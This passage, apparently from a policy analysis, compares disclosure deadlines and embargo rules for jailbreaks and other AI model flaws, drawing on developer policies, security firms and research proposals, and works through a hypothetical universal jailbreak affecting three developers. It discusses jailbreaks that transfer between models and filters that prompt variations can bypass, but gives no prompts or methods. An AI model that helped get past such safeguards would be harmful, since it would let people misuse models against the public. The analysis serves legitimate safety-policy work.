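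### Whether fixability explains the difference

A developer could defend these double standards by pointing out that jailbreaks are harder to remove than ordinary bugs. That difference is a reason to give developers more time or to withhold the prompt.

Anthropic's policy for bugs in its own software also sets no publication date and asks the finder to wait for written notice, although Anthropic can fix a bug in its website as easily as any other company can. Its approach to publication therefore depends partly on whether it is sending or receiving the report. This is common in ordinary security too, where the finder sets the deadline. The weapons bounties go further because the finder signs away the right to set one.

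Fixability also doesn't explain why Anthropic has different rules for cyber and weapons-related jailbreaks, since its classifiers have the same limits in both fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber programme is more open because the government put pressure on Anthropic over Fable 5. The timing fits, but the weapons programme may also be stricter because a biological weapon could do more damage than most cyberattacks. If so, Anthropic keeps jailbreaks secret because they are dangerous, and an easily fixed one would need the same protection until it was fixed.

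Ordinary software is also less fixable in practice than the comparison assumes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports may have been recent, and volunteers maintain much of this software, so the figure does not show that the bugs were hard to fix. But it does mean Anthropic's new deadlines could expire before many bugs are patched.

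Anthropic plans to agree on a timetable with the vendor for software flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a shared technical standard. Anthropic could do the same with people who find jailbreaks. A slower fix justifies a later disclosure date, but it doesn't justify letting the developer alone decide whether the flaw is ever disclosed.

### Security firms that already set deadlines

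Some AI security firms already impose deadlines on the companies they report flaws to. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 90-day deadline, but according to a later passage, the firm publishes 30 days after its report. Mindgard can extend the period if the company receiving the report is making progress.

Mindgard does not mention jailbreaks by name, but a section on language models seems to cover them. The firm accepts that a filter can count as a fix, though perhaps not one that a simple change to the prompt can bypass. OpenAI's first filter against the ChatGPT attack would probably have failed that test. If only retraining can solve the underlying problem, Mindgard will consider allowing more time, provided the developer protects users with filters or other measures in the meantime.

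This is the closest any of these policies comes to a deadline designed for model flaws. It also reopens the dispute over what counts as a fix, which Project Zero has just removed from its own process.

HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* sets a shorter deadline of 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If a vendor does not acknowledge the report within 15 days, HiddenLayer publishes after 45 days. If the vendor is unlikely to fix the flaw in time, it must publish advice on reducing the risk, and HiddenLayer may then share the details. The policy refers to vulnerabilities in software and does not mention jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether it covers them.

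HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its own products to give it at least 90 days' notice before they tell anyone else. That is longer than it gives other companies, but finders do not need its permission to publish afterwards.

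## Proposals for disclosing AI flaws, and who would set the date

Flaws in AI models often transfer, meaning a technique that works on one developer's model also works on others. Most proposals for AI flaw disclosure therefore focus on getting reports to everyone affected, and several contain little or nothing about when to publish.

According to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), people who find a flaw usually keep quiet because they don't know where to report it, email a single company, or post it on social media before someone else can take the credit. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that privately notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

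### A coordinator that sets the date

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a 2025 proposal they wrote with 32 others. People who find flaws would submit a standard report that identifies the model, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Developers would promise not to sue people who research flaws in good faith and follow the developer's testing rules. Developers would also widen their bug bounties, which often cover only security, to include safety and trustworthiness.

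The legal promise affects disclosure dates too. A finder who worries about a lawsuit is in a poor position to insist on publishing.

The fourth part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and pass them to the affected developers, data suppliers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. After a delay, it would also release them to the public. For each sensitive flaw, the Center would set an embargo and handle requests to extend it.

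This is very different from one deadline for everyone. Two flaws reported on the same day could become public months apart, and a developer could ask for more time, which Project Zero no longer allows. Longpre and Appel argue that early publication is riskier when a flaw transfers to other models. They add that many products contain AI models without the public knowing, so it is hard to list everyone who should hear about a flaw.

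The summary does not suggest a standard embargo or a limit on extensions, so a cautious Center could keep a flaw secret for years without breaking any rule in the summary.

### FLARE-AI, a reporting tool

Several of the same researchers have since built part of this system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let finders stay anonymous. Nine offered a way to make a flaw public, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. The team found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

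Organisations that receive reports said they need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act. Only two of the forms, those of Google and the coordination centre CERT/CC, included this question.

FLARE-AI also lets finders include a disclosure plan in their report, with roughly when they intend to publish. They fill in one form, with as few as six required answers, and choose who should receive the report. The tool does not set or enforce a date, so the finder decides when to publish.

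It also doesn't store reports centrally by default. Longpre and colleagues warn that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. This risk would be harder to avoid for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would probably have to keep reports during their embargoes.

The paper has two authors who work at CERT, and FLARE-AI produces reports that CERT/CC can use in its existing process for flaws that affect several companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see this as a first step towards an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. At the launch on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Finders could download a report to send to anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the tool sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process, which may overstate how much of it was working.

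### Proving that a model has a flaw

A developer and a finder can disagree about whether a flaw exists, which makes it harder to say when an embargo should begin or end. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. Since every model makes some mistakes, they argue that a report usually needs statistical evidence. One spam email that gets past a filter shows very little, but an easy way to get spam past it is worth reporting. Some failures are so serious that a single case is enough.

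The finder may struggle to provide this evidence. A developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone, and the finder then can't reproduce the flaw. The developer may also hold the only data that could settle the matter. Cattell and colleagues propose letting finders appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data. Organisers of a testing event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, later used such a panel to settle disputes.

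The proposal has no disclosure deadline, although it cites the 90-day embargo on the ChatGPT attack as an example of cooperation. It lets developers exclude known flaws that they can't or don't intend to fix within a year. An earlier version, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024), explains that all models of a similar type may share a design weakness that current technology can't remove.

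Many jailbreaks could fall under that exclusion, and a developer could use it to avoid dealing with them. But the developer would have to list the weakness in the model's public documentation, so users would know about it from the start, which is more than they learn during an ordinary embargo.

The UK government's advice is more basic. *From bugs to bypasses*, which the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre produced in 2025, considers how far software security methods can help with AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies want disclosure programmes to have a clear scope and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also want developers to review their own safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses they find before inviting the public to look for more.

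Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, also reports the agencies' warning that developers without mature security processes might mishandle reports. That is a reason to build those processes first, but developers could also use it as an excuse for having no reporting channel. The agencies did not settle how to handle attacks that transfer between models or how public the programmes should be.

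### Publishing in stages

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change their confidentiality agreements so that finders can describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay private. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw.

The period ends whether or not there is a fix, so a developer could not keep a finder silent by doing nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say how long the period should be, though they mention older embargoes of "a few months" in ordinary software security.

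In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would get a limited embargo with reasonable time to fix the flaw. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish and would release statistics on how long each model's flaws took to fix. But "reasonable time" is a clear limit only if a fix is possible. The proposal depends partly on their view that developers can usually fix jailbreaks, and Google and Anthropic are less sure of that.

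There is good reason to keep prompts private even after a fix, because a prompt that was harmless when published could start working again. Cattell and colleagues recommend retesting old flaws regularly because a later version of a model may bring one back.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, has already tried publishing limited details. In October, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) gave overall grades to eight models and reported which broad types of attack worked best across all of them. MLCommons withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions, so outsiders do not have to rely entirely on MLCommons' word.

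Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They recommend considering how severe a weakness is, how easily it transfers and whether developers can patch it. Their own decision was easier than one about publishing a new jailbreak, because the benchmark used known types of attack and publication did not have to wait for a fix.

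### Four choices

The proposals differ on when the embargo starts, who can extend it, what the public eventually learns and who hears about the flaw first. The table compares them with Project Zero's current rule, but omits the UK advice because it settles none of these questions.

| Proposal | When the clock starts | Who can extend it | What becomes public | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
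| Project Zero's current rule | When it reports the bug | Nobody, apart from rare exceptions | Full technical details | The vendor |
| Longpre and Appel: Coordination Center | Not specified | The Center handles requests | The flaw report | Affected companies and government agencies |
| Longpre and colleagues: FLARE-AI | The finder decides | The finder | The finder decides | Recipients the finder chooses |
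| Cattell and colleagues: coordinated flaw disclosure | No deadline | No deadline | A report on each accepted flaw | The developer, and the panel if there is an appeal |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave: clearinghouse | When it notifies those affected | Not specified | A general account and statistics | Affected developers and government bodies |

The date the clock starts matters more when a flaw affects several developers. If it starts with the first report, a developer that hears about the flaw on day 60 has only 30 days left of a 90-day embargo. If it restarts each time another affected developer is found, the embargo could last a very long time. Notifying all of them at once largely avoids this problem, but only if the finder or coordinator knows who is affected.

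A clearinghouse could also cause delays. If it grades each report before notifying developers, and the disclosure period starts only at notification, a backlog would lengthen the actual embargo without anyone granting an extension.

### One jailbreak, three developers

Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three developers, A, B and C, and tells all of them on the same day. A blocks it after 10 days, B blocks it after 80, and C never blocks it.

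Under a fixed 90-day deadline, the finder publishes full details, including the prompt, on day 90. A and B have blocked the prompt by then, but anyone can now use it on C's model. People can also look for variations that get past A's and B's new defences, as Dropbox did with ChatGPT. If the deadline were 30 days, the prompt would be public 50 days before B's fix.

This approach puts the most pressure on C. In a real case, the threat of publication might have persuaded C to act. But if the threat fails, misuse of C's model could harm other people because C did not act.

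A coordinator with the power to extend the deadline could give C more time on day 90. That would be sensible if C were close to a fix, and it would have helped B if B had needed 100 days instead of 80. But C asks for another 60 days and has produced nothing by day 150, so the coordinator faces the same decision again. Meanwhile, C's customers don't know about the problem, and an attacker may discover the jailbreak independently.

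The coordinator also has to keep A from announcing its fix too soon. If A announced it on day 10, attackers might try the same approach on B and C. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose allowing a general account of a flaw after a fix, so this would need to mean after every affected developer has fixed it or the set period has ended.

With a fixed date and limited details, the finder announces on day 90 that the jailbreak exists. The finder also states when each developer received the report and when it responded, but leaves out the prompt and the harmful outputs. A and B get credit for their fixes. C has to explain itself, and its business customers can add their own filters or change supplier.

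Attackers would learn that C's model is vulnerable, but they would still have to find the technique. The protection this gives depends on how hard the jailbreak is to rediscover and how much the general account reveals. If a skilled person could recreate the prompt from a short description, the finder would have to say even less.

None of the three approaches protects the public from C. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so the fixes at A and B do little good if C's model is just as capable.

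### The case for a fixed date

A fixed date removes the need to negotiate a disclosure date for each flaw. Project Zero stopped negotiating case by case because it had too many bugs to handle that way, and a busy AI coordinator would have to negotiate with several developers over each flaw. With a fixed date, a developer that stays silent, as SpaceXAI did, also can't prolong the embargo indefinitely.

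A fixed deadline also treats developers equally. Everyone knows the date before they know which developer will be embarrassed, so a large developer cannot use its influence to get a longer embargo than a small one. Such influence would be a particular concern for the clearinghouse, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund its bounties. A coordinator that needs those companies' money and cooperation may find it hard to refuse them more time.

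However, the same deadline can be much harder for one developer to meet than for another. Adding a filter to a hosted model may take days, while retraining a model could take much longer. Limiting the details disclosed would also shift some of the developers' bargaining to what counts as a general account. Clear rules on what to withhold would reduce those arguments but probably not end them.

### The case for a flexible date

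A flexible deadline is most useful when a flaw transfers between developers' models. If the finder learns on day 85 that a fourth developer is affected, publishing full details on day 90 would give that developer only five days to respond. Project Zero made an exception to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown.

The risk of severe misuse is another reason for delay. A coordinator can always publish a jailbreak later, but cannot take it back if it turns out to help people build dangerous weapons. A rule that ignores severity would treat such a jailbreak the same as one that does little harm.

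But waiting helps only if someone uses the time. If nobody can remove the underlying weakness, the developer can make the same argument for every further extension. A coordinator could limit this by allowing one extension, for a stated reason, with a fixed final date. That would help the fourth developer without letting C delay publication forever.

A flaw's severity is also a better reason to withhold the prompt than to hide that the flaw exists. The hardest case is a jailbreak so simple that others could find it just from knowing which model is vulnerable. The coordinator might then have to leave out C's name, which would protect the public from some attackers but remove most of the pressure on C.
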